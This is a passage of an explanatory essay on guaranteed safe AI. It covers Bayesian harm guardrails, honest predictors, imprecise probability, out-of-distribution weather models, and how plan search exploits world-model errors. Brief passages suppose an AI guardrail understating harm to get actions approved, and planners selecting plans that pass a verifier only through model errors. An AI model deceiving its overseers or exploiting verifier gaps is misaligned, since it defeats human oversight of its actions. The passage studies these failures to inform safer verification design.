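Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in a game where an agent chooses among ten levers on a machine. Ten yes-or-no features describe each lever, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to the reward. There are 1,024 possible lists, and the agent starts by treating them as equally likely. Each reward includes random noise, so the agent learns the list gradually. The game ends after 25 turns, or earlier if a reward exceeds a threshold and the machine explodes. Because the agent seeks high rewards, pursuing its goal raises the risk of an explosion.

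The researchers ran 10,000 games with each of several guardrails, which forbade any lever whose estimated chance of an explosion exceeded a set limit. A guardrail that had access to the hidden list allowed almost no explosions with a low limit. With a 10% limit it allowed many, because the risk accumulates over turns. If every turn carried a 10% risk, 93% of full-length games would end in an explosion.

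The general version's results depended heavily on α. With α near 1, the guardrail kept few theories and rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. With α near 0, it blocked almost everything, so the agent was safe but earned very little. The cautious rule from the simpler theorem also blocked nearly everything. With α in between, the general version did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories.

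Since each list has a prior weight of 1/1,024, a guarantee with 95% confidence needs α below about 0.005%, which is so low that the agent can hardly act. When α is larger, the bound holds more often than the theorem guarantees. But for large α, the guardrail usually understated the risk of levers with a 50% chance of exploding, which are the most important ones to catch. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could show the agent some safe actions.

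The game was also made easier by always including the true list among the 1,024. The theorems likewise require the true theory to be one of those under consideration, with a prior weight above zero.

### When every theory is wrong

If the true theory isn't in the set and the observations are independent, the posterior settles on whichever theories have the smallest relative entropy from the truth, as the paper notes. Relative entropy is the measure of mismatch that Frigg and colleagues used for the fish pond. When harm really occurs with probability *p* and a theory gives it probability *q*, it is

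*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

The theory that best predicts the data wins, but it may not be the safest. Suppose an action causes harm in 3% of trials, and the guardrail has two theories, which put the harm rate at 0.1% and 20%. The relative entropy is about 0.073 for the low theory and 0.130 for the high one. The high theory loses because its moderate errors on the many harmless trials add up to more than the low theory's large errors on the few harmful ones.

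The difference, about 0.057, is the average amount by which each trial shifts the logarithm of the odds towards the low theory. After 100 trials with three harms, it is ahead by a factor of e^5.65, or nearly 300 to 1. The number of harms varies by chance, so the odds do too:

| Harms in 100 trials | How often this happens | Odds, starting from even |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 42% | at least 71,000 to 1 for the low theory |
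| 3 | 23% | 285 to 1 for the low theory |
| 4 | 17% | about even |
| 5 or more | 18% | at least 200 to 1 for the high theory |

More data makes the wrong conclusion more dependable. After 1,000 trials, the low theory is ahead about 97% of the time.

The cautious rules don't help in the typical case. With two equally likely theories and δ = 5%, α has to be below 2.5%. After three harms in 100 trials, the odds are 285 to 1 against the high theory, which leaves it with 0.35% of the weight, so a guardrail with α at, for example, 2% discards it. The rule for independent data multiplies each theory's weight by the chance of harm it predicts. It also picks the low theory, because 285 × 0.1% is more than 1 × 20%. Both rules therefore put the upper limit on the chance of harm at 0.1%, but the real chance is thirty times higher. A smaller α would keep the high theory for longer, but after 200 trials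 with six harms the odds against it are about 80,000 to 1.

A simple frequency check would expose the problem. If the harm rate were 0.1%, three or more harms would occur in about one in 7,000 sets of 100 trials. If it were 20%, three or fewer would occur in about one in 1.7 million. Both theories fit the data badly, but Bayes' rule only compares them with each other, so it still favors one of them. A guardrail should therefore also test whether its leading theory fits the data at all. This check works best for harms that are frequent and mild enough to observe, because a disaster that has never happened provides no occurrences to count.

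The set doesn't need to contain the exact truth. A third theory with a harm rate of 5% would have a relative entropy of only 0.005, so it would soon dominate, and its prediction would err on the safe side. An engineer can easily include many closely spaced values for a single harm rate. Nobody can do that for every way the atmosphere or a human body might work, and the 24 climate models show that a set of theories can look varied while all missing the same thing. Bengio and colleagues hope for bounds that use only partial explanations, so that no single theory has to describe the whole world correctly.

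### An honest predictor

A guardrail of this kind would itself be a powerful AI, and could in principle have aims of its own. It might understate the harm of certain actions to get them approved. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, addressed this problem in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026). The paper describes an AI trained only to approximate a Bayesian posterior, and argues that it is unlikely to develop such aims.

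Their design treats most of its training text as evidence that somebody made a claim. "The Earth is flat" becomes "this society stated that the Earth is flat", and the predictor must infer separately whether the statement is true. The training data are fixed in advance, and training never rewards a predictor for what happens after people see its answers. Separate code then uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the log-odds of a specified harm (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of harm to the probability of no harm), compared with giving no answer. If the increase reaches a threshold, the code withholds the answer.

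The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a *dangerous* predictor, one that would raise the risk of the harm too much even with this filter in place. Group all possible predictors by their training loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior. At any point in training,

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group when training starts from random settings. *C* is the largest factor by which training can increase that fraction within a group. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines because it just adds up the groups. Showing that *C* and *R* are small is harder, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can compute either directly in practice.

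Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, and the predictor has to misjudge 100 crucial replies to each of them. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is 10^−20,000. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But errors can be correlated, as with the climate models, and one general tendency, such as trusting reassuring language too much, could produce thousands of them at once. They reply that such broad errors would tend to raise the training loss and move the predictor into another group. But *R* is the largest fraction in *any* group, so for *R* to be small, dangerous predictors have to be rare in that group as well.

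They argue that *C* is small because nothing in training rewards harmful consequences, so training could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. This seems plausible, and it is an advantage over training an AI to please its users. Red-teamers could show that *R* is too large by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses. Failing to find any would not prove that *R* is small.

Even if both numbers are tiny, the theorem concerns only safety according to the posterior. The paper states openly that its definition of "dangerous" uses the posterior's probability of harm, not the real one. In the example with a 3% harm rate, the posterior typically puts the chance of harm at about 0.2%. A predictor that reports 0.2% is honest in the paper's sense, and the theorem doesn't treat the missing 2.8 percentage points as an error. Whether the data are good enough for the posterior to reflect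 the relevant hazards is "not settled by our theorems", according to the paper. The theorem also requires the assumption that the filter works when the predictor matches the posterior exactly, because many individually acceptable answers could add up to a large risk.

The paper requires the set of theories to include a correct one. It supports this assumption by allowing every causal model that someone could write as a computer program, with lower prior weights for longer programs. This makes it much harder to leave out the true theory, but that theory may start with almost no weight. If each extra bit of length halves the weight, a 1,000-bit true theory starts at about 10^−301. The α in the 2024 bound would then have to be even smaller, so the guardrail would have to check an enormous range of strange theories, more than any real computer could search, and some of them would predict disaster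 from almost any action.

### Probabilities with a range

Another response is to describe uncertainty with a set of probability distributions instead of seeking a theory that gets every probability right. Peter Walley developed this approach, called *imprecise probability*, into a general theory in 1991. The *upper probability* of harm is the highest probability that any distribution in the set gives it. If the set contains the real distribution, the real chance of harm can't exceed the upper probability. The robust Markov decision processes that Suilen and colleagues survey already work this way.

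Walley also showed how such a range can narrow as data arrive. After *k* harms in *n* trials, his *imprecise Dirichlet model* gives

*k*/(*n* + *s*) ≤ P(harm next time) ≤ (*k* + *s*)/(*n* + *s*)

The number *s*, usually 1 or 2, sets how much evidence it takes to narrow the range. With no data, the range is 0 to 1. With *s* = 2 and three harms in 100 trials, it is 2.9% to 4.9%, which includes the true rate of 3%. With no harms in 100 trials, it is 0 to 2%. The modeller doesn't need to choose a single prior, but must assume that the next trial is like the earlier ones. The true rate can also be above the upper end of the range. If the true rate is 3%, there is about a 5% chance of seeing no harm in 100 trials, and the model would then give an upper limit of 2%.

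*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, extends this idea to agents that learn and act over time. Each hypothesis is a set of distributions and can leave most of the world undescribed. For example, "Inflow never exceeds 8 units a day" is a complete hypothesis, even though it gives no odds for tomorrow's inflow and describes only the river. The agent assigns prior weights to many such hypotheses, finds each policy's worst case under each hypothesis, and chooses the policy with the best weighted average of these worst cases.

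Suppose an agent makes a plan in the morning for the whole day, based on the worst case across its distributions. If it updates each distribution separately at noon and looks for the worst case again, it may abandon the plan even though nothing unexpected has happened, because the worst distribution for the afternoon may not be the worst for the whole day. Infra-Bayesian updating avoids this by also tracking what the agent would have gained or lost if the morning had gone differently.

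A rough version of the example with a 3% harm rate shows the benefit. Suppose there are three hypotheses: the chance of harm is always between 0 and 1%, always between 1% and 10%, or always between 10% and 50%. Within each range, the chance may change in any way from one trial to the next. The middle hypothesis is true even though it doesn't specify the 3% rate. It would still be true if the real rate moved between 2% and 8% for reasons nobody understood, whereas every theory with a fixed rate would be false.

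After three harms in 100 trials, the agent can reject the highest range of harm rates, which would produce three or fewer harms less than 1% of the time. It can't yet reject the lowest range, which could produce three or more about 8% of the time. A cautious agent would therefore use an upper limit of 10%, more than three times the real rate. The real rate is below this limit but above the 0.1% limit that the Bayesian guardrail typically reached from the same data.

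The guarantees in this field are mostly limits on *regret*, the difference between the reward an agent gets and what it could have got by knowing more from the start. If the real world fits one of the hypotheses, and the agent can learn which, its average reward eventually comes close to or exceeds the best worst-case reward it could have secured by knowing that hypothesis from the start. Kosoy proved bounds of this kind in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) for certain games of repeated choice. In these games, an opponent may pick any outcome distribution that the true hypothesis allows, so the agent doesn't need an exact model of the opponent.

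But at least one hypothesis still has to be true. "Anything can happen" is always true, but engineers can't guarantee anything from it. A stricter hypothesis, such as "inflow never exceeds 8", supports a strong guarantee but may be false. Engineers who choose a set of hypotheses therefore face the same trade-off as those who build a sound over-approximation. The 24 climate models would not be enough, since the truth can lie outside the range they span. The engineers would have to widen that range and find some evidence for how far to widen it.

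Learning also requires the agent to survive its mistakes. A limit on average regret allows early losses as long as they become negligible when averaged over time. This suits an agent that recommends films or places many small bets. Dam operators can't test hypotheses about floods by letting a dam fail, so they need a limit on harm before learning begins.

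## What happens when conditions leave the range the model was built on?

A world model for a dam has to cover floods larger than any on record. If the model was learned from data, the operators have to rely on it outside the range of those data. The best evidence on how well this works comes from weather forecasting. Since 2022, neural networks trained on past weather have overtaken physics-based models on most standard scores, and researchers have tested them on heat and storms more extreme than any in their training data.

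These networks closely resemble the trained black-box simulators at Level 1 of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale. Most learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. A network takes the current state of the atmosphere, predicts the state some hours later, and then uses that prediction as its next input. It contains no equations of motion. In *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, a review of 73 studies, Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) note that a network called GenCast beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 measures.

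### A network trained without strong hurricanes

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network can extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the records. The team removed from the training data of a network called FourCastNet every moment when the air pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). Stronger storms have lower pressure at the centre, so this removed nearly all hurricanes and typhoons of Categories 3 to 5.

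It also removed a quarter of the data. To check that the smaller data set was not the cause of any failure, the team trained other copies with a random quarter missing but all the strong storms left in. They trained five copies on each data set and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

One was Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 140 km/h in a single day in 2023. The copies trained on strong storms predicted this about a day late, but nearly all of their forecasts reached Category 5. The copies trained without strong storms made 255 forecasts from slightly different starting states. In every one, Lee weakened at first and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for the next five days, making it a moderate Category 3 storm at most.

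The results for all 20 storms were similar. If a forecast began when the storm was already stronger than any tropical cyclone in the training data, the network predicted that it would weaken. A few forecasts reached Category 5 pressures, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

Ordinary tests would not have exposed the problem. The network trained without strong storms was about as good as the one trained on all the data at forecasting global weather, weaker storms and even the paths of the Category 5 storms. The spread of its 255 forecasts for Lee did not reveal the problem either, because they all had the same error.

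The team then removed strong storms in only the North Atlantic or only the western Pacific from the training data. These networks did much better on Category 5 storms in the ocean where they had no strong examples, so strong storms in one ocean were useful training for another. The networks predicted that every one of these storms would strengthen, and many of the forecasts reached Category 5. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, the forecasts were about as good as those of the full network.

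Winter storms outside the tropics did not help in the same way, although all the networks had trained on many with pressures below 988 hPa. These storms get their energy from temperature contrasts, while hurricanes get theirs from water vapour condensing above a warm sea, so pressure and wind are related differently in the two. Examples of the same mechanism seem to have mattered more than examples of the same pressure.

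*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, a follow-up study, examines the 2024 floods in Dubai. The rainfall was about twice the regional maximum in the training data, yet two learned models forecast it up to eight days ahead. Messori and colleagues recount the proposed explanation, which is that similar events had occurred elsewhere in the world. An event can therefore exceed the local record and still resemble events in a global model's training data.

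### Record heat, cold and wind

*Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) made a much broader comparison. For each grid point and calendar month, it took the most extreme values from 1979 to 2017 as the records. The published version, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026), counts 162,751 cases of record heat over land in 2020, 32,991 of record cold and 53,345 of record wind. One heatwave can account for many of the heat cases because it covers many grid points.

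The team compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Over all days, the learned models mostly had smaller errors. For record heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at nearly every lead time. The learned models predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. They also tended to fail on the same events, so comparing them with each other would have missed much of the error, as happened with the climate models that shared an error.

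Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, object that even a perfect forecast could show this pattern. Each of the three learned models issues a single forecast, and training to minimise squared error pushes it towards the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40, 42 or 44°C, and the record is 41°C. The forecast that minimises expected squared error is the average, 40°C, which is below the record even though the chance of breaking it is 40%. When the record is broken, this forecast is on average 3°C too low, and when the temperature reaches 44°C, it is 4°C too low. The error therefore grows with the margin above the record, although the forecaster had the correct odds.

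HRES instead simulates one possible course of the weather. In the example, this is like picking one of the five temperatures at random. Such a forecast predicts records as often as they happen, but frequently on the wrong days.

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later tested how much the scoring mattered in the original comparison, whose lead author also worked on this paper. It counted misses and false alarms in 2022 for forecasts one to ten days ahead.

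| Model | Heat records missed | Cold records missed | Wind records missed | Heat-record forecasts that were false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 47% | 49% | 62% | 65% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 70% | 91% | 50% |
| Aurora | 73% | 65% | 90% | 29% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 94% | 96% | 50% |

HRES usually does better than the learned models when only days with a broken record are scored. When the score penalises false alarms more than misses, the learned models usually do better at longer lead times. Biegert and colleagues conclude that all the models contain roughly the same amount of information about extremes.

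For a verifier, a miss is worse than a false alarm, because it may let a dangerous plan through, while a false alarm may block a safe one. On that basis HRES is the better of these models, but it misses about half of all heat records, so it is far from a sound over-approximation.

### Newer models do better

Learned models that produce an ensemble of possible outcomes have since overturned part of Zhang's result. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two of them, an operational version of GenCast and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for 2022. Both gave better probabilities for record heat at every lead time up to five days. The temperature exceeded every member of the physics-based ensemble in 39–45% of record-heat cases, but exceeded every member of WeatherNext 2's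 ensemble in only 9–17%.

Wessel and colleagues also compared the forecasts with thermometers at 5,778 weather stations. The learned models still did better, but 50–52% of the station records were above every member of their ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. Some of these misses are unavoidable. Even a perfect 50-member ensemble leaves about 2% of all outcomes above its highest member, and record heat is especially likely to be among them. A forecast for a whole grid cell also can't match every thermometer in it. But a verifier that used the hottest member of a learned ensemble as an upper limit would have been wrong for about half of the station records.

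Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles and found that all of them beat the physics-based one on record heat and cold. Three of the four also did better on record wind, although some lost this advantage for more extreme winds at longer lead times. For heat, the learned models' advantage grew as the threshold moved further beyond the old record.

Much of that gain came from days when no such heat occurred, so it is weaker evidence of successful extrapolation than it seems. For the most extreme threshold, two days ahead, the physics-based ensemble predicted exceedances more than eight times too often. WeatherNext 2 scored 61% better than the ensemble over all days, but its error on actual exceedances was 18% larger. There were only 28 of these, many probably from the same few heatwaves, which is too few to conclude much about the worst heat.

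Forecasts of tropical cyclones have improved similarly. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard et al., 2026) found that a learned model called FGN gave better probabilities for a storm's location than ECMWF's ensemble in about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but still predicted peak winds that were too weak. Google's WeatherNext Cyclones largely solved that problem by also training on expert records of nearly 5,000 storms. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson et al., 2026) reports that WeatherNext Cyclones beats leading physics-based models on path, intensity and size, typically by a day or more of lead time. Its average error in a storm's position five days ahead is 230 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's ensemble.

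Learned models now forecast average weather, most moderate temperature extremes, the probability of record heat, and tropical cyclones better than physics-based models do. The evidence on heavy rain is mixed, and physics-based models still tend to do better on the peak winds of other storms. When the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) announced the published comparison in May 2026, a co-author said that for the most extreme events "physics-based models remain indispensable". The later studies of record heat make that hard to defend as a general claim. But they only compare the two kinds of model, and outperforming a physics-based model doesn't show that a learned model is good enough for a proof.

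### Learned formulas in a warmer climate

Climate modellers had met the same problem earlier. In 2018 Stephan Rasp, Michael Pritchard and Pierre Gentine replaced a climate model's conventional formulas for clouds with a neural network trained on more detailed simulations. The network worked well on a simplified, ocean-covered planet, but failed when they warmed the sea by 4°C. A network trained on both the original and the warmer climate could handle the temperatures in between.

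One remedy is to choose inputs whose distribution changes little with warming. At 80% relative humidity, air contains about 22 grams of water vapour per kilogram at 30°C and about 28 grams at 34°C. A network that uses the amount of vapour as an input may receive values in a warmer climate that were absent from its training data. If it uses relative humidity instead, the input is 80% in both cases. Tom Beucler and colleagues developed this approach in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* (2024), where they also replaced temperature with a measure of how readily air rises. The networks then stayed accurate across a wide range of climates, but the tests covered only their separate predictions, not a climate model running with them.

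The remedy depends on the physical insight that clouds respond more to how close the air is to saturation than to how much vapour it contains. If the relationship between the new inputs and the clouds also changes with warming, the model will still give wrong answers, even when those inputs stay within the range it was built on.

NeuralGCM, a hybrid model that Google researchers published in 2024, calculates the large-scale flow of air from physical equations and uses a neural network for the rest. It forecasts weather well and can reproduce decades of past climate, but its developers reported that it does not extrapolate to substantially different climates. The flow equations still hold in a warmer world, but the neural network may no longer be accurate.

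Hybrids that combine learning with physics have been more successful in weather forecasting, where Messori and colleagues find that they give some of the largest and most consistent gains. For the July 2023 floods in northern China, a regional physics-based model gave useful warnings of 400 mm of rain 3 days ahead when data on the surrounding weather came from a global physics-based model, and 8.5 days ahead when it came from Pangu-Weather, a machine-learning model. In ECMWF's 2025 real-time competition for forecasts several weeks ahead, a system that used machine learning to correct other forecasts did best for every variable and lead time.

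Even simple corrections can help. Wessel and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction to the physics-based ensemble, which reduced the share of heat records that were hotter than every member's forecast from 39–45% to 9–16%. But the corrected ensemble then predicted records too often, so the correction had partly replaced missed records with false alarms.

### A good average hides the states that matter

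Tropical cyclones occupy about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations, according to a figure that Chalumeau and colleagues cite. Suppose a model's typical error is 1 unit everywhere, and a change to the model triples it inside cyclones. The global root-mean-square error becomes

√(0.995 × 1² + 0.005 × 3²) ≈ 1.02

It rises by only 2%, so an engineer comparing models by their global scores could easily miss the change. If the specification is about storm damage, almost everything relevant to it happens in that 0.5%.

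The reservoir's operators would face the same problem if they replaced their inflow ceiling with a learned model. Given a storm unlike any in its training data, the model might predict a normal rise in the river, just as FourCastNet predicted an ordinary hurricane. The verifier would then prove that a normal release is safe. The proof would not show that the storm was unusual, because the verifier only receives the model's output. Predicting probabilities instead of a single number would help only if the model assigned a substantial probability to the extreme outcome.

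### Adding physics or more data

One response is to build physical laws into the network. A model that must conserve water, for example, can't predict that floodwater will vanish between the rain gauge and the reservoir. Such constraints are valuable for verification because they hold for storms of any size. But they only rule out physically impossible forecasts, and a forecast of a Category 3 hurricane can obey every law of physics and still be wrong.

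Sun and colleagues checked one such law, that the inward pull of low pressure in a hurricane roughly balances the forces pushing the rotating air outwards. FourCastNet's forecasts broke this balance within about 200 km of the centre, even when the network had trained on every storm. Since the version trained on every storm still predicted Category 5 storms fairly well, the broken balance probably doesn't explain why the other version failed.

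There is better evidence for widening the training data. Training on strong storms from another ocean improved FourCastNet, and training on a detailed archive of past storms improved Google's cyclone forecasts. For events that have never happened, the examples have to come from simulations. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of the 2022 Atlantic hurricane Fiona until a weather model turned it into a storm like Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012. The simulated storm's central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's.

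Running simulations for longer would be wasteful, because most of the extra data would be ordinary weather. In the University of Chicago's *AI is good at weather forecasting. Can it predict freak weather events?*, Sun's co-authors suggest using AI to steer physics-based models towards the extreme cases that would improve training most. This seems promising, but a simulated storm contains the errors of the model that produced it, including those in its parameterizations, and a network trained on it can learn them. Someone also still has to think of the kind of event to simulate.

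### Declaring an operating range

Another option is to use a model only where there is good evidence for it. Makers of self-driving cars similarly specify an "operational design domain", such as certain roads in daylight without snow, and the car is not supposed to drive itself outside it. In guaranteed safe AI, the declared range would become a premise of the proof. According to the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, a physics simulator may come with explicit assumptions about where it is valid, whereas a learned model relies on assumptions about its data and how well it generalises. Someone has to write these assumptions down before a verifier can use them.

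Checking each input against its lowest and highest values in the training data can miss new combinations of those inputs. Suppose the reservoir's records include heavy rain on dry ground and light rain on wet ground. Heavy rain on wet ground would pass the check, even though the model has no data on it. FourCastNet's training data contained pressures below 988 hPa in winter storms, so a global limit on pressure alone would also have let strong hurricanes through.

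A stricter rule would accept only conditions that are a weighted average of conditions in the data. Zhang and colleagues explain that this goes too far because, with as many variables as a weather model has, almost every new day is likely to fail the test. A useful range therefore has to reflect how the system works. A hydrologist might treat heavy rain on wet ground as a separate case because the water runs off instead of soaking in. Deciding which differences matter requires understanding the system, which a black-box model was supposed to make unnecessary.

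The guarantee also has to allow for the chance that conditions leave the range:

P(harm) ≤ P(conditions leave the range) + P(harm while conditions stay inside it)

Suppose a verifier shows that the chance of an overflow is at most 0.1% a year as long as no day brings more than 60 mm of rain. As with the river's inflow, forty independent years of records without such a day would support a limit of only about 7.5% a year on the chance of leaving the range. The guaranteed limit on the chance of an overflow is then about 7.6% a year. Nearly all of that comes from conditions the world model doesn't cover, so improving the model inside the range would hardly change it.

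Operators can reduce the risk if an alarm detects unfamiliar conditions in time for them to switch to something safer. They can also narrow the range, but then conditions will leave it more often. A self-driving car can stay parked when it snows, but a reservoir has to keep operating through a storm.

### Conditions that AI creates

Unlike a hurricane forecast, a powerful AI that acts in the world changes what its model has to predict. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that such AI will itself create conditions without precedent. As a small example, self-driving cars may make human drivers more aggressive.

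Electricity grids could face a larger version of this. Suppose their operators have decades of records in which households switch on appliances at different times. An AI then starts to schedule the charging of a million electric cars and picks the cheapest hour for all of them. At 7 kilowatts each, the cars draw 7 gigawatts at once, about as much as several large power stations produce. The records contain no such jump, and more years of them wouldn't help, because no AI was scheduling the charging then.

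A verifier can deal with part of this if the world model includes the AI's own actions. It can calculate the 7 gigawatts in advance and reject any schedule that would take the grid outside its declared range. The responses of people, companies and other AI systems are much harder to cover. A second company's AI may respond to the same low price by choosing the same hour. Each schedule could then pass its own check while the two together overload the grid. To cover that, the model would have to allow for a wide range of demand from the other system, and as usual the verifier would then reject some safe schedules.

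## Does choosing plans by their score in the model select for its errors?

When a planner uses a world model to choose actions, it tries many plans in the model and keeps the ones that score best. Some plans score well because they are good, and others because the model overestimates them. The scores don't distinguish the two, so the planner keeps both, and its chosen plans run into the model's errors more often than ordinary behaviour would. Weather forecasting is different, because a model that is bad at predicting record heat doesn't make record heat more likely.

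For this reason, climate models' good record on global temperature is less reassuring when an agent uses a model to choose plans. The emissions in the 17 projections that Hausfather and colleagues checked were not chosen for scoring well in a model. A climate agent would search thousands of geoengineering plans for one that cools the planet without disturbing rainfall. If the model's cloud formulas understate the damage from a few of those plans, the agent will probably propose one of those few.

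### The safest-looking of a thousand plans

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that when people estimate the value of several options and take the one with the highest estimate, that estimate tends to be too high, even if each estimate is right on average. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, so whoever picks that option can expect to be disappointed by that much. With 30 options, the expected disappointment is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay on the paper.

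The same thing happens with estimates of risk. Suppose a planner considers 1,000 plans for the reservoir, and every one has a true overflow risk of 1%. The model's estimates are often off by a factor of three in either direction. More exactly, the error in the base-10 logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, or half a power of ten. The lowest of 1,000 such errors is on average 3.24 standard deviations below zero, which is 0.5 × 3.24 = 1.62 powers of ten. The safest-looking plan therefore appears to carry a risk of

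1% / 10^1.62 ≈ 0.024%

This is about forty times too low. The table shows how the effect grows with the number of plans.

| Plans considered | Typical apparent risk of the best | Chance that at least one appears to be below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.38% | 7% |
| 30 | 0.095% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.024% | almost 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.004% | almost 100% |

If the verifier accepts any plan with an estimated risk below 0.1%, about 23 of the 1,000 plans pass, although all of them are ten times too risky. The AI can get one accepted without wanting to deceive anyone, by proposing plans until one passes, which takes 44 attempts on average.

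When the plans differ in true risk, search also finds safer ones. Suppose the true risks vary around 1% as widely as the model's errors do. The best of 1,000 plans then appears to carry a risk of about 0.005%, and its true risk is typically about 0.07%. That plan is 14 times safer than usual, but the model still understates its risk by a factor of 14. Differences between the options reduce the optimizer's curse more slowly than the original paper reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) traces the mistake to the paper's simulation. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 originally reported.

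Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior judgement about how good such options usually are. In the example with varying risks, this means moving each estimate halfway back towards 1%, measured in powers of ten, which turns 0.005% into the correct 0.07%. But the engineers have to know how large the model's errors are. If they think the errors are half their real size, they will report 0.015%, about five times too low.

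### When a longer search gives a worse plan

Reinforcement learning researchers call this problem *model exploitation*, and control engineers wrote about it in the 1990s. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a learned model of a video game. The agent found ways of moving that kept the fireballs from appearing, but these movements worked only in the model.

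*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured how such plans emerge during a search. In one task, Wall, an agent has to get from one room to another through a door. The planner samples 300 sequences of actions and keeps the 30 that come closest to the goal according to the world model. It then samples 300 new sequences similar to those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. After every round, not just the last, Tian's team ran the current plan in a simulator that stood in for reality.

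The predicted result kept improving, but the real one did not. The plan succeeded on 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 rounds, and 28% in a search of 60 rounds. At the end of the normal search, the final plan failed on more than half of the problems that plans from earlier rounds had solved. At round 10, about 85% of a difference in predicted score between two candidate plans was real. By round 20 only 44% was, so the planner was selecting mostly for model error.

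Tian and colleagues found the cause in the training data. In the images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the recorded positions showed it moving one. The model learned both, so it underestimated how far an action moves the agent, and the search favoured actions that were too large. The model's error on ordinary test data had looked normal. Its predicted scores also barely distinguished failing plans from successful ones, because the planner had already pushed both towards a perfect score.

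Not every planner has this problem. Tian's team tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. Seven lost 14% to 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual scores for its own planner on one task and found little difference, probably because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step.

The same thing can happen with real robots. *PlayWorld* (2026) trained models that predict video of a robot arm handling objects. One model was trained on human demonstrations, which were mostly successes, and its most common mistake was to show a failed grasp succeeding. When the researchers used this model to improve a robot's policy, the policy began to exploit such mistakes, and the robot's real success rate fell. They also trained a model on 30 hours of the robot playing alone, including many slips,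 collisions and missed grasps. Policies improved inside that model did up to 65% better in reality than those improved inside the first. So exploitation depends on which mistakes a model makes, and training on examples of failure can remove some of the mistakes that are easiest to exploit.

### What search can and can't exploit

If the world model is a sound over-approximation and the proof is valid, search can't produce a plan that breaks the specification. The planner could try a billion plans and submit the most extreme one that passes. A plan that raises the reservoir by up to 4 units a day for ten days uses all 40 units of free room, but it still doesn't overflow. (It might do some other harm that the specification doesn't mention.)

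A probability estimate offers no such protection, and neither does a statistical upper limit that is right 95% of the time. If engineers calculate such a limit separately for each of 1,000 plans, about 50 of the limits will be too low, and a planner that looks for low limits will tend to pick one of those. A limit that stays reliable during such a search has to hold for all the plans at once, as the Bayesian bound from Bengio and colleagues does under its assumptions. A margin based on past errors has a similar weakness, because those errors come from plans that people chose for reasons other than their score in the model.

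A model that is sound almost everywhere is more misleading. Suppose a bug in the reservoir model makes one unit of water vanish whenever the gates close and reopen within an hour. The planner, whose task is to save as much water as possible, proposes releasing only 2 units a day and closing and quickly reopening the gates twice a day. In the model, the level rises by at most 8 − 2 − 2 = 4 units a day, so the verifier proves that the reservoir is safe for ten days. The real level can rise by 6 units a day, and at that rate the reservoir overflows on day 7.

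No human operator would move the gates like that, so years of comparing the model with the reservoir would not reveal the error. The formula (1 − *e*)ⁿ for a model that is occasionally wrong doesn't help either, because *e* must be the chance of an error under the plan the AI chose, and the engineers measured it under ordinary operation.

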